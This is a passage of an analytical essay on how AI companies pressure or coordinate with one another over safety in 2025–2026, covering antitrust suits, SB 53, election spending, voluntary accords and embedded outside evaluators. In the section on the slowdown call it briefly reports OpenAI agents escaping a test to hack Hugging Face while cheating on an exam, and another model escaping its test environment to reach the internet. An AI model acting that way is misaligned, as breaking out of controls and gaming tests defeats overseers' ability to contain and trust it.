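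On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's reply as a decision to go ahead anyway.

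The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. They do not need to, because under the engineers' case a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is no defence. Their difficulty is proving an agreement. Altman promised to match Anthropic's outside evaluators and agreed in general terms that the industry should pace itself, but neither statement set a limit on anyone's models. The request for a waiver is also not illegal in itself under *Noerr*, though a judge might still admit it as evidence of the companies' intent.

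### How the authorities responded

US officials were mostly sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Two days later Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI, and that any leading AI company with a concern could have a meeting. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

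That looked bad for companies that had just called a waiver necessary, but by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Koenig described the exemption they wanted as "broad", whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported resistance in Congress as well.

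A US waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where an agreement to hold back development could face the same objection as the diesel cartel. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Companies can still ask it for informal guidance on new questions. The 2023 guidelines also allow some technical standards outside the sustainability chapter, but mainly voluntary ones, which would not help AI companies that wanted to hold each other to a limit.

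The EU already sets some minimum safety standards by law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Companies do not need an agreement with their competitors to follow these rules.

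Perlman (2026) reports in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* that the EU's antitrust chief has also argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk. Amodei warns in his essay that commercial incentives can instead drive a race to the bottom. A US court hearing a case about a pacing agreement would not decide who is right, because the engineers' ruling leaves that question to Congress.

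## Pressure on AI companies that support regulation

Competition law leaves companies largely free to put political pressure on a rival, and most of the pressure on AI companies that support regulation has been political. Anthropic is the main example, because it has backed binding rules that other AI companies opposed or merely tolerated. Its opponents include officials and investors as well as competitors, so it is often hard to tell how much of the pressure came from other AI companies.

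### What SB 53 required

SB 53 replaced a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the earlier bill, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because the tests it required could soon have become outdated.

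The new bill mostly required disclosure. Its main duties fell on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They had to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counted as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

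Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments. It argued that the bill would require what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did in some form, and that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic was supporting a fairly low minimum standard, so its rivals had much less to fear from the endorsement than the other cigarette makers had from Liggett's admissions.

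OpenAI did not join Anthropic in supporting SB 53, though it also did not fight the bill to the end. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to count developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that OpenAI said it could "live with" SB 53, but only after the bill had passed.

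The trade associations were more hostile. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to a joint letter quoted in the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They complained that the bill exempted small developers whose models might be just as dangerous, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked Newsom to veto the bill, mainly because it thought such rules should be federal and objected to an audit requirement that legislators later removed.

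These letters are poor evidence that Anthropic was punished for its endorsement. The Consumer Technology Association wrote nearly four weeks before the endorsement, so its letter cannot have been a response. The joint letter criticised the bill but not Anthropic. None of these documents records an association expelling Anthropic, although an association could drop a company from a committee without announcing it.

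### The charge of regulatory capture

The clearest reaction to Anthropic's position came from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who on 14 October 2025 accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was scaring people into supporting rules that would suit it and hurt its competitors. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a rush of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups.

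Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". According to The Decoder, the dispute was really about SB 53. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic had turned to a state law only because Congress was moving too slowly. A week later Amodei published a longer reply. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes his argument that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics". He also listed Anthropic's work with federal agencies. Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025) reports that Hoffman, an investor, also defended the company.

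Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether someone with his ties to Silicon Valley money was being hypocritical. He also spoke for a government that buys AI and can regulate it, so a company had more reason to worry about his disapproval than about a competitor's.

The charge does not fit SB 53 very well. The bill would have done little to raise rivals' costs, because Anthropic and its largest competitors already published most of what the bill required. It did not cover most start-ups, and the business associations complained that it exempted too many of them.

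The charge is stronger against Anthropic's later proposals, which would burden start-ups more. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing by independent auditors and for government power to stop the release of dangerous models, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. When Sacks repeated his accusation that August, Fortune (2026) summarised it as a claim that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wanted. That seems exaggerated, since OpenAI and Google could presumably afford auditors too.

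### Who pays for Leading the Future

Some of Anthropic's opponents were also preparing to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates. It favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

The super PAC's biggest donors have close ties to OpenAI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm is an investor in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sludge (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given another $25 million between them by April 2026. Sludge also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity among the donors.

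This is about as close to peer pressure as the political fight over AI gets, but most of the named donors gave as individuals, and Brockman's gift does not show that OpenAI approved of it. Leading the Future also launched in August 2025, before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so its founders cannot have set it up to punish that endorsement. They were probably reacting to state regulation in general.

The network's size was part of its strategy. It claimed to have raised $125 million by the start of 2026, but its filings showed only about $50 million. A politician deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill may respond to the larger number. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticises the industry, told WIRED the group had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety.

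### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future carried out its threat against one politician, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The version of the act that the state legislature first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times SB 53's maximum, and gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

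Bores lost even though Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to help him. It is hard to tell how much the attacks contributed to his defeat, since his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's donors helped to stop a candidate who had written a law they disliked but did not get a nominee who clearly opposed such laws.

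The campaign also caused trouble for the donors. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political campaign, according to a journalist's report quoted in the newsletter thezvi. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

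In the earlier worked example, each rival lost a known amount by punishing a leader. These donors could not know their full losses in advance, because their own employees might turn against them.

### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026, and another $20 million in July, to Public First Action, the policy arm of the Public First network. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the network in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* quotes the company as saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy.

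Anthropic's donations to the group could not go to candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using its first gift to influence federal elections, and had disclosed this only when Transformer asked about the rules on political donations by government contractors. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports that Anthropic put a similar restriction on the second gift and extended it to state and local elections.

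The restriction matters less than it might seem. Public First Action could still advertise about issues, and one advertisement told New Jersey voters that the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer". A donation for public education can also free other donors' money for campaigns. Transformer argued that the confusion had helped Public First, because politicians believed that a rich company was ready to defend them. Leading the Future got the same advantage from its large fundraising claims.

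Anthropic's Amodei personally donated $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and several employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times.

### The November 2026 midterms

Transformer had worried that, without Anthropic's money for campaigns, Public First would be a "paper tiger". It ended up reporting more spending than its opponent:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
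|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winning congressional candidates | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th district | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

The spending totals and the results come from NDTV Profit. The writer Molly White's tracker gives a lower figure of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, so the totals probably cover different things.

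Leading the Future won a larger share of its races mainly because it chose easy ones. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. It did badly in the harder races. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Its candidates also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for candidates backed by crypto and AI groups in the first twelve competitive races called, but that count includes candidates backed by the crypto industry, which spent much more.

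Public First's results were also mixed. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First's most important success was in California, where Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, also won.

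The results are weak evidence about the effect of either side's spending. Democrats did well across the country, and many voters were angry about data centres, which are a different issue from catastrophic risk. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* also reports that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general-election races. The results still make the threat against legislators less convincing, because although one legislator who wrote a state AI law lost a primary, two others who did are going to Congress.

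Candidates who receive an industry's support do not always back its positions after they win. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. The group's spending may still help it in Congress, because blocking a law there takes far fewer votes than passing one.

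The direct cost to Anthropic was small. Its $40 million in donations equals about 0.06% of the $65 billion it raised in a single funding round, which valued the company at $965 billion. Investors may have been nervous about its support for regulation, but they still invested. Smith & Wesson did not have that investor support a year after its settlement.

### Illinois and the leaked federal bill

In 2026, OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that Anthropic opposed. If opposing a competitor's preferred bill counted as a sanction, Anthropic would have been sanctioning OpenAI.

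In October Anthropic came under pressure from its usual allies after Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* describes the bill's terms. The Commerce Department could get a model blocked only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay the evaluators who checked their models, and those evaluators would not need a common licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

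Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Wiener, whose own bill Anthropic had supported a year earlier, said the draft did not protect the public well enough. The blog thezvi objected that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said by contrast that the draft would classify too many systems as frontier models and hurt start-ups.

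Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the safety advocates within days. He said the company had never meant the draft to contain everything it wanted, and he pointed out that the risk threshold came from existing California law. The draft also went further than earlier proposals by letting a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. But Cimino conceded that the section on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. He also said Anthropic would reconsider the threshold and look for ways to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators.

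The advocates got a quicker concession from Anthropic than Sacks had in a year of accusing it. One likely reason is that Anthropic's reputation for safety depends partly on their good opinion, which gives them some leverage its opponents lack. They were holding a company that usually leads on safety to a minimum standard. However, none of them was a competitor, and Anthropic had so far promised changes but not published a new text.

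### The Pentagon dispute

The government took the harshest measure against Anthropic in March 2026, when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted guarantees that nobody would use them to spy on Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons. The dispute led to a ban on federal contracts with the company, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic dona hasta 40 millones de dólares a un grupo* (2026).

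Courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

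The designation was a government sanction, and the dispute behind it was about the terms on which Anthropic sold its models, not its support for regulation. Competitors could benefit by taking over the military work Anthropic lost. That would give them a reason to keep quiet about the designation, but winning a customer that a rival has lost is ordinary competition. The designation may still affect how competitors behave, because any AI company that insists on the same limits now knows it could be treated the same way. The government has therefore in effect capped the safety conditions a military supplier can demand.

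### Meta and the EU code of practice

In 2025 most of the leading AI companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explains that signatories promise to write safety frameworks and document their models, but do not have to publish everything. Meta was doing less on this issue than its peers had agreed to do.

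In a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed the European code as compliant with state rules. Signatories could then have avoided duties that Meta, which had refused to sign, would still have faced unless it made a separate safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter does not mention Meta, and OpenAI was obviously trying to reduce its own paperwork. California did not adopt the idea in that form. SB 53 lets state officials accept federal rules as a substitute if they are at least as strict, but makes no such allowance for a European code.

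No clear penalty from the signatories is publicly known, though they could have complained to Meta in private. They also had little need to punish the company, because the EU's AI Act applies to Meta and its competitors whether or not they sign the voluntary code.

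## Whether AI companies hold one another to joint safety commitments

Meta suffered no obvious harm from refusing to sign the European code. AI companies that sign joint safety promises have also risked little by breaking them, because none of the main agreements sets a penalty. The consequences for a company that falls short depend on who notices and whether they complain.

### What the companies have promised together

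| Commitment | What the companies promised | What it provides for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | To test models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks | No penalty |
| Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the limits they set | No penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 | To support safety research and share information about threats | Its launch terms required members to show a commitment to safety, but set out no way of removing one that stopped |
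| White House accord, September 2026 | To run four layers of controls and audits | No penalty |

Seven companies signed the White House voluntary commitments in 2023, and nine more joined later. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the closest thing the leading developers have to a trade association for safety.

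The newest commitment is a one-page accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside assessor, and have an independent board committee read the reports and ensure that problems get fixed.

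*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. The accord gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*.

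The accord gives competitors a weak role too. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they could use those meetings to question a careless member. But the audit reports go to each company's board, so its rivals may never see them. The chief executives of nuclear utilities, by contrast, hear every plant's grade.

### How well companies kept the earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each of their 2023 promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, with eleven scoring zero. A company that scored zero could still have had good security that it had not disclosed.

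The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asks a panel of experts to grade the companies on safety more broadly. In its December 2025 index, no company got higher than a C+.

The clearest case of peers criticising a laggard came in July 2025, when xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. TechCrunch reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for this, one of them calling it "reckless". xAI published a report on the model the following month. The criticism may have helped, but the researchers spoke for themselves, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have taken any action against xAI.

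In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety promises it made in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Its competitors had little reason to join the criticism, since they might publish a safety report late themselves.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

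The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework say that some precautions benefit society much less if only one company takes them. The framework recommends these precautions to the whole industry, and says Google's own adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. A later version of the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on its own, arguing that stopping would not help anyone if less careful competitors carried on. TIME reported that the company would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed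 its competitors' safety efforts.

A clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards if its competitors lower theirs can help keep everyone's safeguards in place. Suppose three developers all have safeguards at level 8 on some scale, and one considers dropping to 4 to release its models sooner. It will gain customers if the other two stay at 8. But if it expects them to drop too, it has much less to gain and would have to live with the extra danger, so it may stay at 8.

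The same clause can also release companies from a floor. Suppose the third developer is already at 4 and doesn't care what the others do. The second may then drop to 5 and the first to 6, each still claiming to be safer than the worst company. The least careful developer has in effect set the standard for all three. (The levels are invented.)

Which of these happens depends on whether the laggard expects to lose anything when others follow it. A company that is behind in the race may expect to lose very little. The clauses also let a company that wants to relax its safeguards judge for itself whether a rival's are comparable. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change at least gives outsiders something to dispute.

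Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' efforts obliges it to do more when a rival does. But the 2026 revision of its safety commitments is still a serious retreat, because a promise to pause that applies only to the company in the lead gives every other company a reason to think somebody else should stop first.

### How the call to slow down spread

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity exam. OpenAI temporarily paused its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted governments and companies to prepare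 for a slowdown, not to start one yet.

Some companies had slowed down temporarily by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the reactions. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour after the essay appeared that "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. At 7 p.m., Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

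The other cigarette makers took Liggett to court on the day of its second settlement, while three of Anthropic's main competitors endorsed its position within nine hours. Endorsing an essay required almost nothing of them, and they had good reasons to do it. The Hugging Face attack had frightened the public, members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections, and Berkowitz thought that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

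Amodei had made one commitment that required Anthropic to act whether or not other companies did. Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

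Musk and Hassabis backed the essay in general terms, but neither promised evaluators the same access in the replies as Berkowitz quotes them, so nobody can accuse their companies of breaking a promise to provide it.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

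His challenge was hostile, but it also put some useful pressure on both companies to follow through.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of the company. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting progress, so the releases did not break any promise. But they show that the September statements hardly restricted anyone, because nobody had specified what pace would be too fast.

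OpenAI paused training and testing of its most advanced models in late September after one of them escaped its test environment and reached the open internet, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed its safety requirements. OpenAI was responding to its own incident and its researchers' concerns, so this is poor evidence of pressure from other companies.

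### Whether the companies let the evaluators in

Anthropic has carried out most of its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risk. It can require redactions, but METR may publicly question them.

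Those terms took some bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish than METR does. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

METR reported its first results on 5 November, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The work must have begun by about 20 August, before Amodei's essay, so his pledge cannot be what first led Anthropic to give METR access. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the extra speed came from using AI in its own research.

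Anthropic tied one of its safety promises to a warning line, the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by the time Anthropic reached that line, it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development. In August, Anthropic reported that it did not believe it had reached the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the line.

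An outside body had publicly questioned a leading company's account of its own progress. A minimum safety standard needs this kind of scrutiny, which the 2023 and 2024 promises did not provide. Readers still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

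OpenAI has done less than it promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- METR will carry out two assessments, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
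- Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo and METR are capable organisations, and no law forced OpenAI to give them access. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

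Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of assessment yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

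Apollo Research secured the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Outsiders can then see how far OpenAI's terms fall short of Anthropic's, which gives OpenAI's competitors and employees something specific to criticise.

In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls only for independent assessments of whether a company's controls work, and OpenAI plausibly meets that requirement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the company did not mention Altman's September pledge, and thinks it appears to be retreating from it.

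The accord probably got assessors into companies that had promised nothing, but if Mowshowitz is right, it also gave a company that had promised more an easier standard to meet. A joint promise can lead a company that is ahead on safety to do less, even when no rival objects to it doing more.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its control over how models behave. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

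According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company is presenting these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others.

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in October, when it told investors that it was postponing a training run by more than a month. The website accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could presumably check the dates, which is one reason their access matters.

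No competitor is known to have matched the delay, though it was announced only days ago. No competitor is known to have punished Anthropic for it either, and competitors stand to profit from it. The larger effect may come through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that once a few candidates had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

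This is his own account, and it makes his company look good. But if it is roughly right, a company can easily press its rivals to do more in this way, without any agreement among them. Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may praise a practice simply to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

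### Proposals for stronger peer pressure

Other proposals would have AI companies check or stop one another. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model fails would pause some of its work, and other developers would pause similar work when they heard of the failure. They would all resume only once adequate precautions were in place. The pressure to take part could come from public opinion, a contract, a shared auditor or the law.

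The scheme would remove the main disadvantage of stopping work, which is that rivals continue. It would also give companies a reason to run weak tests, because finding a danger would halt their own work. A shared auditor would help counter that incentive. A private contract to pause would raise the antitrust problem that Amodei wants a waiver to solve.

Hassabis has proposed a standards body for the most advanced AI. Such a body could run the same tests on every company and publish the results, so that companies lagging on safety could no longer choose their own tests. But if the developers controlled it, the least willing member might be able to weaken each standard, as members of trade associations often can. Smaller companies would also worry that the largest ones were writing rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

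Musk suggests that competitors review one another's models. Competitors are among the few who understand the models well enough, and they would suffer too if a rival's accident turned the public against AI. But a reviewer from a rival company could exaggerate a fault to delay a better product, and could also learn how the product works. Anthropic redacted a nonprofit's report to keep information from other developers, so it seems unlikely to let those developers inspect the unredacted material. Sharing such details could also speed up the AI race. Nuclear utilities could be frank with their inspectors partly because they competed so little with one another.

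Amodei does not think voluntary pressure is enough. According to Diario TI, he argues that a single company's refusal to comply could endanger the public. He wants a law that would let regulators block dangerous models and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is at most a quarter of that, which gives some idea of how long even a leading company will wait while its rivals are free to continue.

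Any limit on speed, whether peers or regulators enforce it, also needs a way to measure speed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. METR's work at Anthropic suggests he is only slightly too pessimistic. After 11 weeks with unusually good access, METR estimated that the company was progressing at between 1.3 and 3 times its earlier rate. If the companies had agreed never to exceed twice their earlier rates, METR could not have said with any confidence whether Anthropic had complied.
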